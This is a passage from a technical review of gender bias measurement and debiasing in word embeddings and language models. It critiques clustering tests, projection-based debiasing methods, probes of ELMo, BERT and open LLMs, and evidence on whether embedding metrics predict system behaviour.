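The requirements also include no threshold for a harmful score. Real vectors are almost never equally similar to two groups of words, so nearly every embedding counts as biased under this definition. Cluster accuracy would fail the trustworthiness requirement, because two clusters can match gender labels no better than chance even when every occupation word leans toward one gender.

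### Languages with grammatical gender

In Spanish and French, every noun has a grammatical gender. In Spanish, for example, "luna" (moon) is feminine and "sol" (sun) is masculine. Articles and adjectives change to match, so feminine nouns share many neighbouring words that masculine nouns lack. Job nouns combine this grammatical signal with the gender of the person and any stereotype about the work. "Profesora" means a female teacher, while "profesor", like the Russian "uchitel", can mean a teacher of either sex.

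Xiao and Li (2026), in *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts*, tried to separate grammar from meaning. They worked with contextual embeddings, in which a word's vector depends on its sentence, and used almost 6,000 nouns for lifeless things in each language. Since a table has no sex, the difference between masculine and feminine nouns of this kind should mostly reflect grammar. Their procedure had three steps:

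1. Place each noun in neutral template sentences or in sentences from Wikipedia, and compute its vector.
2. Estimate a grammatical gender direction, most simply by subtracting the average feminine vector from the average masculine one.
3. Remove this direction from all vectors, then measure how much of the gender gap remains for lifeless nouns and for 100 pairs of job words, such as "actor" and "actriz".

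When the researchers removed a grammatical gender direction calculated as a simple difference of averages, the gap between inanimate nouns shrank by 93% on average, while job pairs kept 82% of theirs. With a linear classifier's direction, the gap between inanimate nouns shrank by 77% and job pairs kept 80%. Grammatical and personal gender therefore seem at least partly separable. However, the paper defines the two measures inconsistently. In one version, the researchers measure the remaining gap along the direction they have just removed, where it would always be zero. The reported figures make sense only if they used a separate direction for semantic gender, as another passage describes.

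Xiao and Li conclude that template sentences give the cleanest grammatical direction. But when neither source of sentences is weighted, template sentences do better on the paper's combined score in only three of the six combinations of language and model. Ordinary Wikipedia sentences do slightly better in the other three.

The study does not test stereotypes about jobs. A gap between "actor" and "actriz" is legitimate because the words refer to people of different genders, and it doesn't measure whether acting counts as women's work. A mixed list of masculine and feminine job nouns could cluster neatly by grammatical gender, with "enfermera" (female nurse) next to "ingeniera" (female engineer). Using only masculine forms would hold grammatical gender constant, but human ratings of those forms would have the same problem as the Russian ones.

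### Word selection, labels and distances

These problems can affect a clustering result by changing which words enter the test, which labels they get, or how far apart their vectors are.

| Source of instability | Word selection | Labels | Distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word pair | Different words become extreme | Words near zero flip | No change before debiasing; afterwards, a different direction is missing |
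| Word form | One form may qualify without the other | Singular and plural can differ | Each form has its own vector |
| Frequency | Common words move towards the male end | Some labels follow frequency | Common words draw together |
| Number of dimensions | Little change above about 128 | Little change above about 128 | Random words become less similar |
| Grammatical gender | Nouns can look extreme because of grammar | Labels can follow grammar | Nouns with the same articles draw together |

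In tests that use only the most gendered words, changing the word pair affects which words are selected more than whether they are labelled male or female. If scores are normally distributed and those from two word pairs correlate at 0.5, about 92% of the thousand words that Gonen and Goldberg chose with one pair would keep their labels with the other. Only about one in six would still be among the 500 most extreme on their side, so the two experiments would cluster mostly different words. Tests on occupations can use the same words with both pairs, but the labels are less stable, because a job that scores only slightly female with one pair is almost as likely to score male as female with the other.

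Researchers can check for these effects by repeating an analysis with different word pairs and at different word frequencies. *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models* (2026) tests a result based on a gender direction in five bands of word frequency, using both five and ten word pairs in each. The estimate is negative in all ten cases, ranging from −0.147 to −0.259. A clustering study could run similar checks by selecting its words with several sets of pairs and matching the male-labelled and female-labelled words for frequency. If the clusters still followed gender, neither the choice of pairs nor word frequency could easily explain them.

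## Debiasing methods that aim at the clusters

Between 2020 and 2022, several groups of researchers published methods to break up the clusters reported in 2019. Their experiments can also test whether the clusters reflect a general store of gender information. If the clusters do, destroying them should weaken the other signs of gender too. Occupations should lose their gendered neighbours, and a classifier should no longer be able to tell which words used to lean male. In several of these experiments, the clusters disappeared but the other signs remained.

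### Cluster-Debias and the unfolding step

Yuhao Du and Kenneth Joseph, in *MDR Cluster-Debias* (2020), suspected that hard debiasing removes the wrong direction. It takes its direction from ten word pairs, but the clusters consist of hundreds of other words, which may be spread along a different line. Their method, Cluster-Debias, estimates that line from the words themselves:

1. Subtract the vector for "she" from the vector for "he".
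2. Use this difference to pick the 1,000 most male and the 1,000 most female words.
3. Compute the first principal component of these 2,000 word vectors.
4. Subtract from every vector in the embedding the part that lies along this component.

The method still removes only one direction, but it is the direction along which k-means split the words. Suppose there are two equally large groups of words whose centres lie at a distance $m$ on either side of a common centre, along a direction $u$, and the words in each group scatter around their own centre with variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction. The variance of all the words is then $\sigma^2 + m^2$ along $u$ and $\sigma^2$ in any perpendicular direction. So $u$ is the first principal component, and k-means splits the words along it too. Removing $u$ makes the centres of the two groups coincide.

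The method therefore almost guarantees a low cluster accuracy, especially as the 1,000 test words should all be among the 2,000 that determined the component. In a GloVe embedding trained on Wikipedia, the accuracy was 53%, close to chance (51%).

Du and Joseph also tested a version with an added step that tries to flatten any curved structure in the embedding before the method removes a direction. This step sorts the vocabulary by frequency, takes 1,000 words starting at the 5,000th, and describes each word as a mixture of its nearest neighbours. It then looks for new positions that preserve these mixtures, and applies the resulting map to the whole vocabulary. The window leaves out the most frequent and the rarest words because frequency shapes their vectors.

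The table shows the results for their own GloVe embedding. The classifier is the same type Gonen and Goldberg used. Guessing would score 50%.

| Treatment | Cluster accuracy | Neighbour correlation, occupations | Classifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfolding only | 100% | 0.88 | 99% |
| Cluster-Debias | 53% | 0.74 | 80% |
| Unfolding, then Cluster-Debias | 55.6% | 0.38 | 51.8% |
| Unfolding, then hard debiasing | 91.5% | 0.38 | 86% |

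Cluster-Debias removed the clusters, but the classifier still labelled four words in five correctly, and occupations largely kept their gendered neighbours. Many small differences can together produce this accuracy. If two groups of words differ by only a tenth of a standard deviation in each of 299 independent directions, a classifier that combines all the directions can label about 81% of the words correctly.

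The treatments in the last two rows both lowered the neighbour correlation to 0.38, but one left almost no clusters and the other left them nearly intact. Unless one of the identical figures is an error, cluster accuracy is a very weak guide here to an occupation's neighbours.

Du and Joseph conclude that the clusters are partly due to curved structure. Their k-means results don't support this, because Cluster-Debias broke up the clusters just as well without the unfolding. Their classifier results give it more support, since accuracy fell from 80% to 51.8% when unfolding came first. But this is only one classifier, and a different type might have succeeded, as happened with another method described below.

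### The borrowed rows

Du and Joseph copied the first three rows of their table from Gonen and Goldberg. The row for hard-debiased GloVe gives a cluster accuracy of 0.925 and a neighbour correlation of 0.606, but Gonen and Goldberg measured both figures on word2vec. The row for the original GloVe embedding combines a cluster accuracy from word2vec with a neighbour correlation from GloVe.

The paper says that Cluster-Debias beats hard debiasing on all the cluster-based tests, but its table shows Cluster-Debias doing worse on occupations, with a neighbour correlation of 0.74 against 0.606 (lower is better). This isn't a fair comparison, because Cluster-Debias was applied to GloVe, which started at 0.820, and hard debiasing to word2vec, which started at 0.747. Ding and colleagues found 0.716 for GloVe after hard debiasing, which would make the two methods about equally effective at changing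 an occupation's neighbours.

### Pronouns and film reviews

Du and Joseph also tested the embeddings in a coreference program, which works out whom a pronoun refers to. The test sentences, from the WinoBias set, come in two versions. In one, the pronoun fits the stereotype of the occupation, as when "she" refers to a secretary, and in the other the pronoun contradicts the stereotype. The gap between the program's scores on the two versions indicates how far it relies on stereotypes.

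| Treatment of GloVe | Gap in points |
|---|---|
| None | 20.54 |
| Cluster-Debias | 18.44 |
| Unfolding only | 17.88 |
| Gender-neutral GloVe | 15.95 |
| Hard debiasing | 14.42 |
| Unfolding, then Cluster-Debias | 13.93 |
| Unfolding, then hard debiasing | 13.60 |

All the rows here come from embeddings that Du and Joseph trained or treated themselves. Cluster-Debias, which removed the clusters, narrowed the gap by about two points. Unfolding alone narrowed it slightly more, although it left the clusters at 100%. The combined method did about as well as hard debiasing. The paper gives no spread over repeated training runs, so a half-point difference between two methods isn't meaningful, but the mismatch with the cluster scores is too large to be noise. Du and Joseph draw a similar lesson, warning against a "whack-a-mole" approach and asking for more tests on practical tasks.

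The combined method also made the embedding less useful for classifying long film reviews. A program that judged whether these reviews were positive or negative was right 80.9% of the time with ordinary GloVe and 68.5% with the treated embedding. Since guessing would get half of them right, the program lost about 40% of its advantage over guessing. Accuracy hardly changed on a set of short reviews. The treated embedding did better than the original on five standard tests of word similarity, with an average correlation of 60.2 against 56.2, so those tests alone would not have revealed the loss.

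Du and Joseph suspect that removing gender information is the cause. The unfolding seems at least as likely, since it moves every word in the vocabulary, but they don't give the result for unfolding alone.

### Double-hard debiasing

*Double-Hard Debias* (2020) blames word frequency for the surviving clusters. To show that frequency affects the gender direction, the researchers doubled the sentences containing "boy" in a body of text and trained GloVe again. The length of the difference between "boy" and "girl" changed by 5.8%, against 1.8% for "man" and "woman", and its angle to the other gender differences shifted. Earlier work had found that the largest principal components of an embedding partly encode frequency. The proposed method removes one such component before hard debiasing:

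1. Subtract the average word vector from every vector and compute the principal components.
2. Remove the first component, apply hard debiasing, sort the 500 most male and 500 most female words into two clusters, and record the cluster accuracy.
3. Put the component back and repeat step 2 with each of the others in turn.
4. Permanently remove the component that gave the lowest cluster accuracy, then apply hard debiasing.

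| Embedding and treatment | 100 words per side | 500 words per side | 1,000 words per side |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, hard debiasing | 59.0% | 62.1% | 68.1% |
| GloVe, double-hard debiasing | 51.5% | 55.5% | 59.5% |
| word2vec, hard debiasing | 79.5% | 74.3% | 79.8% |
| word2vec, double-hard debiasing | 71.0% | 52.3% | 56.7% |

These steps don't check whether the chosen component is related to word frequency. In GloVe it was the second largest, which is plausible for a frequency component. In word2vec it was the eighth, although the earlier work recommended removing only about the top three from a 300-dimensional embedding. The eighth component may be another direction in which male-labelled and female-labelled words differ. If so, the method would work equally well, but its success would be little evidence about frequency.

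The extra removal in double-hard debiasing had little effect on the associations of first names. In word2vec, the WEAT effect size for family and career words was 1.80 after hard debiasing and 1.73 after double-hard debiasing, while cluster accuracy fell from 74.3% to 52.3%. In GloVe, the three reported effect sizes changed by no more than 0.02.

The coreference results are much better. The study gives separate gaps for two sentence templates in WinoBias.

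| Treatment of GloVe | Cluster accuracy, 1,000 words | Gap, first template | Gap, second template |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 29.0 | 15.2 |
| Gender-neutral GloVe without its gender number | 99.7% | 10.2 | 6.7 |
| Hard debiasing | 62.1% | 19.7 | 2.3 |
| Hard debiasing of all words, including gendered ones | 62.1% | 10.4 | 3.6 |
| Double-hard debiasing | 55.5% | 7.7 | 0.9 |

Double-hard debiasing has both the lowest cluster accuracy and the smallest gaps, as one would expect if the clusters mattered, but the other rows don't follow this pattern. On the first template, gender-neutral GloVe without its gender number has about half the gap of hard debiasing, though its clusters are almost unchanged. Extending hard debiasing to words like "he" and "mother" also nearly halved the gap without changing the cluster accuracy, because the clustering test leaves those words out. The pronouns'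 own vectors seem to matter a good deal to a program that resolves pronouns.

### Why hard debiasing scored 92.5% in one study and 74.3% in another

Hard debiasing removes the direction common to ten word pairs, so part of the "he" and "she" direction survived in the 2019 test. A rough calculation suggests that what survived could explain much of the gap between the 92.5% that Gonen and Goldberg found for word2vec and the 74% to 80% in *Double-Hard Debias*.

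Zhang and colleagues found that the directions of the ten pairs have an average cosine of 0.5 with one another. If every pair of directions had exactly this cosine, the common direction would have a cosine of

$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + 9 \times 0.5}{10}} = \sqrt{0.55} \approx 0.74$$

with each of them. Removing it from the difference between "he" and "she" would leave $\sqrt{1 - 0.55}$, or 67%, of that difference. In random data, the 500 words at either end of the "he" and "she" line are almost five standard deviations apart. About 3.3 of these would remain after the removal, enough to separate roughly 95% of the words if k-means found the split.

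So an embedding with no gender information outside the direction between "he" and "she" could score about as high as the real one did in 2019. The true effect is probably smaller, since "he" and "she" are likely to lie closer to the common direction than an average pair. Still, the 92.5% is weaker evidence that gender is spread over many directions.

The later study should have no such remainder. Its 74.3% is well above chance and is the better estimate of how well other directions separate the words, although its unscaled vectors may also have affected the figure.

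### Repeated projection

Cluster-Debias and double-hard debiasing each look for one better direction. Iterative null-space projection (Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) instead removes directions over many rounds. Each round trains a new linear classifier and removes the directions it relies on, which makes that classifier useless. The rounds continue until a classifier can find no more directions to use.

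"Null It Out" ran iterative nullspace projection for 35 rounds on GloVe, using 7,500 male-labelled, 7,500 female-labelled and 7,500 neutral words. A linear classifier separated the two genders perfectly at the start but scored 49.3% on held-out words at the end. The V-measure, which scores how closely the clusters match the gender labels, was 0.0031 after the projection. That corresponds to a cluster accuracy of about 53% if the two clusters were equal in size.

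After ten rounds of removing directions learned from data, a linear classifier scored 54.4%, compared with 80.7% after removing ten directions given by the usual word pairs. After the full 35 rounds, the associations between first names and words for careers, mathematics and science were no longer significant.

A small neural network, which can combine directions in more complicated ways than a linear classifier can, still recovered the labels with 85.0% accuracy, and the neighbour correlation for occupations stayed at 0.734. Ravfogel and colleagues had expected the network to recover the labels, because the method protects only against linear classifiers. They also mention that the curved classifier from the 2019 study did no better than chance on the same vectors. Du and Joseph obtained their 51.8% with that type of classifier, so a neural network might have found gender in their embedding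 too.

### One projection instead of many

Two papers from 2022 show that a single projection is enough if one chooses it well. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, average the vectors of the male-labelled words, average those of the female-labelled words, and remove the direction between the two averages:

$$w = \mu_{male} - \mu_{female}$$

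A linear classifier with a wide margin depends mostly on the words nearest the boundary between the groups, so removing its direction may leave most of the words still separated. The group averages depend on all the words, but a few extreme words can shift them. The researchers describe a version that is less sensitive to such words, based on a kind of median, but it is too slow to compute exactly in 300 dimensions.

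The table compares this with 35 rounds of repeated projection on the same embedding.

| Measure | Repeated projection | One mean projection |
|---|---|---|
| V-measure of two clusters | 0.0067 | 0.0053 |
| Accuracy of a small neural network | 85.0% | 81.6% |
| Neighbour correlation, occupations | 0.734 | 0.745 |
| Changes among 120 nearest neighbours of random words | 43 | 8 |

A single projection reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender to 50.6%, a level that repeated projection took 14 rounds to reach. The remaining signs of gender were about as strong after either method, but the single projection changed the rest of the embedding far less.

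Repeated projection did seem to have extra benefits. It improved the match between the embedding and people's similarity ratings from 0.373 to 0.489, while the mean projection gave 0.385. It also lowered two of the three name associations further. Haghighatkhah and colleagues tested whether these gains had anything to do with gender by following the mean projection with 34 projections along random directions. The similarity score rose to 0.478 on average over 500 runs, and random projections alone brought it to 0.447. For the name associations, random projections after the mean projection gave much the same results as the full 35 rounds. Most of the extra benefit therefore came from having fewer dimensions. Few studies in this field include such a control, and without one a side effect can easily be mistaken for successful debiasing.

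Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, set up the search as a contest:

$$\min_{\theta} \max_{P} \sum_n \ell\left(y_n,\; g^{-1}(\theta^\top P x_n)\right)$$

Here $x_n$ is a word vector, $y_n$ is its gender label, $\theta$ holds the weights of a linear classifier, $g^{-1}$ turns the classifier's output into a prediction, and $\ell$ measures the prediction's error. Training adjusts $\theta$ to reduce the error and $P$ to increase it, where $P$ is a projection that may remove only a fixed number of directions. For GloVe, removing one direction brought the accuracy of linear classifiers down to about 50%, while repeated projection had not reached that level after removing 20. The V-measure also dropped steeply from 1. But a classifier with a curved boundary and a small neural network each recovered gender with more than 90% accuracy.

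In 2020, the success of repeated projection suggested that gender was spread over dozens of directions. The later papers found that one direction accounts for the clusters and for all the gender information a linear classifier can use, but it isn't the direction of the word pairs. This may explain why the clusters survive hard debiasing, which removes the word-pair direction, and why WEAT scores fell only slowly when Kresin and colleagues removed components of the pair differences in 2026.

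However, the one direction may reflect more than gender, because the line between the averages of male-labelled and female-labelled words includes every difference between the two groups, such as subject matter. Removing it would break up the clusters whether gender or subject matter held them together.

### Causal and counterfactual methods

Two other methods try to separate gender from the rest of a word's meaning instead of looking for a direction to delete. Ding and colleagues note that "bride" and "bridegroom" carry information about weddings as well as gender. They first remove from each word everything in the space spanned by 11 pair differences, such as "he" minus "she". Then they subtract the influence of gendered words like "bride" from other words, estimate how much of the removed part these adjusted words can account for, and add that much back.

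This put only 14 more of the 1,000 words in the wrong cluster than hard debiasing did. The classifier's accuracy fell further, from 90.7% to 85.5%. Ding and colleagues describe their results as the state of the art, but their comparison leaves out *Double-Hard Debias*, which had already reported 55.5% on the clustering test for GloVe.

Shin, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Neutralizing Gender Bias in Word Embeddings with Latent Disentanglement and Counterfactual Generation*, train a neural network to rewrite each vector as 295 numbers for meaning and 5 for gender. Words in a gendered pair must have the same meaning numbers, and training penalizes meaning numbers that can be used to predict gender. For a neutral word like "housekeeper", the network then produces a counterfactual vector with the opposite gender, and the debiased vector is the midpoint between the two.

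One version of this method had the lowest cluster accuracy and the lowest neighbour correlation for occupations of all the methods in the study. The researchers also asked 18 people to judge analogies from the embeddings. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means no gender bias, this version scored 0.615, against 0.447 for the original embedding and 0.491 for hard debiasing. Its analogies made less sense than the original embedding's (0.744 against 0.875), but more sense than those from hard debiasing (0.652). The scores varied widely and the panel was small, but few debiasing studies collect human judgments.

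### Tuning to the clustering test

A debiasing method can lower cluster accuracy without removing any gender information. Suppose every word vector has 300 numbers and a length of 1, and someone adds one more number to each, either +10 or −10, chosen by coin toss. K-means would then split the words by the coin toss, and cluster accuracy would fall to about 51%. The original 300 numbers would still contain every gender difference, and a classifier could learn to ignore the new one.

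Low clustering accuracy shows only that some other difference between the words is larger than the gender difference. A low score was at least a hopeful sign before methods were designed around the test, but if a method uses the score to decide what to remove, a low score mainly confirms that the method found something whose removal lowers it.

*Double-Hard Debias* is the clearest case, because it uses cluster accuracy to choose which component to remove and then reports cluster accuracy on the same kind of word list. The method also works on words that weren't used to make that choice. The test with 1,000 words per side includes 500 new ones per side. If the original words kept their scores in this larger test, the new ones would have scored about 64% in GloVe and 61% in word2vec, compared with 74% and 85% for hard debiasing. But the study reports neither a classifier test nor the neighbour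 correlation for occupations, which could have shown whether the method removes gender or only the split that k-means finds. When Yarrabelly and colleagues applied it to occupation words with human labels, cluster accuracy was close to chance both before and after.

With the other methods, breaking up the clusters made no visible difference to how gendered an occupation's neighbours were. The neighbour correlation was 0.74 after Cluster-Debias, 0.734 after repeated projection and 0.745 after mean projection, although all three brought cluster accuracy close to chance. It was 0.716 after hard debiasing, which left GloVe with a cluster accuracy of 80.5% in the study by Ding and colleagues.

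This could mean that the methods failed to remove gender, or that the neighbours come from the same field of work, as with "chemist" and other science words. The correlation of 0.38 after unfolding is equally ambiguous. Unfolding may have helped remove gender, or it may have moved occupations away from words about their own field. Du and Joseph don't list the neighbours that changed.

Comparing matched jobs such as "hairdresser" and "barber" would help distinguish these. None of these methods used such pairs to choose what to remove, so if a method reduced the difference between the paired words, that could not be because it had been tuned on the test pairs.

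## Gendered groupings in language models and the behaviour of systems

The debiasing methods of 2020 to 2022 worked on embeddings that give each word a single vector. A language model computes a new vector each time a word occurs, so "nurse" has one vector in "the nurse finished his shift" and another in "the nurse finished her shift". Testing these contextual embeddings for gendered groups requires extra decisions, and any groups found may not affect what a system does.

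### Gender from the sentence and gender from the word

ELMo, a language model from 2018, builds a first vector for each word from its letters. A network then reads the sentence in both directions and adjusts each vector based on the words around it.

If a sentence is about a male nurse, a vector for "nurse" that leans male is correct. A gender lean suggests a stereotype only if it comes from the job word itself rather than the context. In *Gender Bias in Contextualized Word Embeddings*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2019) looked for both sources of gender in ELMo. They took 400 sentences that contained a gendered word, swapped its gender ("he" for "she", for example), and subtracted the occupation word's vector in one version from its vector in the other. Two principal components stood out among these differences, whereas only one stands out in a static embedding. In a plot of a few sentences,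 one component separated male contexts from female ones, and the other separated "lawyer" and "developer" from "cashier" and "nurse".

The component that groups the jobs is hard to interpret. Subtracting two vectors of the same word cancels whatever the word contributes in every sentence, so the differences can show only how its vector changes with the swap.

A classifier gave clearer evidence that an occupation word's vector contains information about gender from the rest of the sentence. Using only that vector, it correctly identified the person's gender in 95.1% of male examples and 80.6% of female ones. With about 62 test examples of each gender, the gap is nine examples. ELMo's training text may help explain the gap, since it contains more than three times as many male pronouns as female ones. Even near stereotypically female jobs, male pronouns outnumber female ones by 81,000 to 36,000.

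### Clusters and neighbours in ELMo

Basta, Costa-jussà and Casas (2019), in *Evaluating the Underlying Gender Bias in Contextualized Word Embeddings*, ran Gonen and Goldberg's tests on ELMo. For each word in the clustering list, they took its vector in a random sentence from a collection of news text. They then ran k-means with two clusters. They did this ten times, with new sentences each time. Cluster accuracy ranged from 69.1% to 71.3%, averaging 70.1%.

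| Measure | word2vec | word2vec, hard debiasing | ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster accuracy | 99.9% | 92.5% | 70.1% |
| Classifier accuracy | 98.25% | 88.88% | 85.56% |
| Neighbour correlation, occupations | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.89 |

The word2vec figures are Gonen and Goldberg's. Basta and colleagues quote them with two slips, swapping the classifier figures and giving 0.747 as 0.774.

ELMo's clusters are less gendered than those of a debiased embedding, but the neighbours of occupation words are more gendered in ELMo than in an embedding that has not been debiased. The paper's abstract favours the reading that contextual embeddings are less biased, but its conclusion is more cautious and recommends the classifier and the neighbour test for future work.

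The cluster scores favour word2vec over ELMo because the word list, which Gonen supplied, contains the most gendered words in the Google News word2vec embedding. If words' positions along ELMo's gender direction correlate at only 0.3 with their positions in the news embedding, and both sets of positions follow bell curves, even a perfect cut along ELMo's gender direction would put about 22% of the words on the wrong side. With a correlation of 0.5, it would be about 8%. ELMo's score of 70.1% may partly measure how well the two embeddings agree. Testing ELMo on its own most gendered words would have made the comparison fairer.

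Using a single sentence per word also adds differences unrelated to gender. One word may come from a report on interest rates and another from a report on a war, and k-means may split the words by subject. Basta and colleagues used one sentence per word to avoid placing the same word in both a male and a female cluster. Averaging each word's vectors over many sentences would also have avoided this, with less noise.

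The neighbour correlations of 0.89 and 0.606 are not directly comparable, because Gonen and Goldberg counted neighbours from the whole vocabulary, while Basta and colleagues seem to have counted only other occupations. The correlation also varied between runs, from 0.801 to 0.961. ELMo takes spelling as input, so any job titles in the list that end in "-man" or "-ess" may be neighbours partly because of their shared endings.

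Basta and colleagues report a direct bias of 0.03 for ELMo and 0.08 for word2vec. Part of this difference comes from the size of ELMo's vectors, which usually have 1,024 dimensions. Random vectors of that size would score about 0.025, compared with 0.046 for random vectors with 300 dimensions.

A classifier trained on labelled examples can recover the old gender labels from ELMo almost as well as from hard-debiased word2vec, so ELMo's low cluster accuracy does not mean that the gender information is gone.

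### A stated gender against a stereotyped job in BERT

In *Is She Even Relevant?*, Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove (2026) tested what happens when a sentence contradicts a stereotype. They trained a Dutch version of BERT, a language model that learns by filling in missing words, on about 26 million words from 508 books. They measured a gender direction in the model's vectors but did not cluster occupations or test what a system does with those vectors.

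The researchers collected vectors for gendered Dutch words, such as "king" and "queen", and trained a linear classifier to separate male from female. They took the direction the classifier used as the gender direction. By about the twentieth pass through the training text, the classifier could clearly separate the genders, and its accuracy levelled off just above 92%. The most informative of the 768 numbers in each vector gave 77% accuracy by itself, but removing it made almost no difference, so the gender information is spread over many numbers.

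They then built 5,148 sentences of the form "the woman is a plumber" and checked whether the job word's vector fell on the same side as the person's gender. They used labour statistics to classify jobs as stereotypically male or female. The vector matched the stated gender in 82.5% of stereotypical sentences and 43.7% of the others. Dutch also has female endings for some jobs, as in "verpleegster" for a female nurse, while the unmarked "verpleger" can refer to anyone.

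| Subject and form of the job word | Match, job fits the stereotype | Match, job contradicts it |
|---|---|---|
| Man, unmarked form | 93% | 40% |
| Woman, unmarked form | 60% | 9% |
| Woman, female ending | 97% | 83% |

For unmarked forms, a job word's position along this direction appears to have depended almost entirely on the job rather than the subject's gender. Male-typed jobs fell on the male side 93% of the time when the subject was a man and 91% when it was a woman. Female-typed jobs fell on the male side 40% of the time with either subject.

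The zero point of the scale is less certain because the formula for scoring job words leaves out a constant that the classifier adds before deciding between male and female. This omission could make the vectors look more male or more female overall, but it would not explain why changing the subject had so little effect.

The model may also store the person's gender in another word's vector, such as the one for "woman", or in a part of the job word's vector that this direction misses. Zhao and colleagues could usually recover a person's gender from the job word's ELMo vector, but they used a nonlinear classifier trained on job words. Klein and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusions apply only to what their linear probe can measure.

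### First names and jobs in four open language models

*On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (An, Baumler and colleagues, 2025) studies both a gender direction and models' answers. It uses four fairly small models whose internal vectors researchers can access: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, OLMo-7B and Phi-3.5-mini.

An and colleagues found the gender direction much as Bolukbasi and colleagues did in 2016, using the same word pairs except Mary–John, which they left out because the study is about names. To get a single vector for each gendered word, they averaged its vectors over 6,000 Wikipedia sentences. Half of these originally contained the word, and half contained its partner, which they replaced with the word. The first principal component of the differences between paired words explained 32% to 42% of the variation. To test the direction, they predicted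 the usual gender of 470 first names, either from a name's full vector or from its position along the direction alone. For Llama, both methods were about 75% accurate. For Mistral, accuracy fell from 74% with the full vector to 68% with the direction alone, so the direction misses some of the gender information in that model. Random directions gave accuracies of 47% to 56%.

The researchers then tested whether a job changes how a model represents a name. In the prompt "Dakota is a nurse. Is Dakota male or female? Answer: Dakota is", the name appears both before and after the job. These models process text from left to right, so only the vectors for the name after the job can reflect it. Stereotypically female jobs moved the name toward the female end and made the answer "female" more likely, while stereotypically male jobs had the opposite effect. The effect was largest for names that both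 women and men have. In three of the four models, strongly gendered names changed much less.

This may be a sensible inference for an ambiguous name, since most nurses are women. An and colleagues also tested a case in which gender should not matter. They gave the models real biographies from 28 occupations, with names and pronouns removed, and asked for each person's occupation. They inserted each of the 470 names into the same 270 biographies per occupation, which took about 3.6 million prompts per model.

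Llama recognised dietitians more often when they had female names and pastors more often when they had male names. The correlation between accuracy and the share of people with the name who are women was 0.68 for dietitians and −0.55 for pastors. In one example, Llama called the same person a personal trainer under the names Duc, Hunter and Dakota, but a dietitian under the names Ivory, Laquinta and Bonnie. However, the biography mentions pregnancy and becoming a mother, so male names made the text unusual for reasons unrelated to dietetics.

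To connect the internal direction with these errors, the researchers calculated a second correlation for each occupation, between a name's position along the gender direction and the probability the model gave to the correct job. Across the 28 occupations, the rank correlation between the two sets of correlations was 0.61 for Llama and 0.76 for Mistral. The internal measure did not reflect the biased predictions for "nurse" and "journalist", and it suggested bias for "physician" and "accountant" where the predictions showed none.

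Some agreement between the two sets was likely from the start. A name's position along the direction follows the share of women who have the name, and the probability of the correct job largely determines whether the model gets it right. The two sets could agree even if the model never used the gender direction to predict a job. Showing that the model does use it would require changing the direction and seeing whether the predictions change.

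### Changing an internal direction

Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, ran this kind of experiment with a direction for expertise instead of gender. To find the direction, they averaged a model's internal vectors for sentences like "I've studied this topic in depth for years", did the same for sentences by beginners, and subtracted one average from the other. They could then add the direction to the model's vectors as it ran, or subtract it, a technique called steering.

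Steering two models by adding or subtracting an internal direction for expertise changed their decisions about 111 résumés for an IT job. Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, recommended hiring 49.6% of the candidates without steering, 74.6% with the direction added and 24.8% with it subtracted. For Llama-3-8B, the figures were 95.3%, 98.9% and 41.2%. An internal direction can therefore affect what a model does, which a correlation alone could not establish.

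The evidence on gender is much weaker. Fuentes and Mueller write that their models' expertise scores vary with gender and race even where the answers do not, but they report no significant differences by gender or race in one caption. Hiring rates did not differ significantly between demographic groups either. In Llama, rejected candidates often had higher expertise scores than accepted ones, so a direction that changes decisions under steering may not explain the decisions a model makes without steering. Steering by an amount equal to the difference between women's and men's scores would show whether that difference could affect hiring.

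### Assumed gender at each stage of training

Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, measured only outputs. They asked OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, to write short stories about people in 15 occupations. They compared the base model, which has learned only to continue text, with versions saved after each of three later stages: training on example answers, on preferences between answers, and on tasks a program can check.

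When the prompt did not specify the person's gender, the later versions produced female characters more often than the base model, with odds 2.31, 2.77 and 3.14 times as high. If half of the base model's characters were women, an odds ratio of 3.14 would raise the share to 76%, but if only 1% were women, it would raise the share to about 3%. Carpenters and mechanics therefore remained mostly men, and secretaries and nurses remained mostly women.

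Training moved the overall balance toward women but left the occupational stereotypes in place. An audit that only counted women would therefore find a much larger change than one that ranked the jobs from most male to most female.

Some of the change may come from the prompts, because the base model continued a first-person description while the later versions followed an instruction to write about someone. The confidence intervals for the three later stages overlap, so the rises between them are less certain than the initial jump. The example answers in the training data did not explain the change. They contained only 7.7% more female words than male ones, and most of their mentions of the 15 occupations were about men.

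When the prompt did state the gender, training increased the variety of stories about men more than that of stories about women. After each training stage, stories about men were more varied in content than the base model's, by 0.69 to 0.99 standard deviations. For stories about women, the increase was 0.27 standard deviations after training on example answers and not statistically significant after the other two stages. This difference would not show up in a count of how often the model chose a woman.

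### Whether embedding measures predict behaviour

Much debiasing research assumes that making an embedding less biased will make the systems that use it less biased. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) found no earlier study that confirmed this, so they tested it with hundreds of trained models in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*.

One study increased or reduced the bias in word2vec and FastText embeddings, either by removing sentences from the training text or by adjusting the trained vectors. It measured each embedding with the association test WEAT, then used it in a system that either identified whom a pronoun refers to or detected hate speech in English or Spanish. If WEAT predicted behaviour, systems using embeddings with higher WEAT scores would have larger gaps in performance between groups.

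Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found no consistent relationship between WEAT scores and application behaviour across their experiments. The WEAT score had a moderate positive correlation with the pronoun gap for word2vec but none for FastText, and the hate speech results showed no overall pattern. They conclude that engineers should test the application itself.

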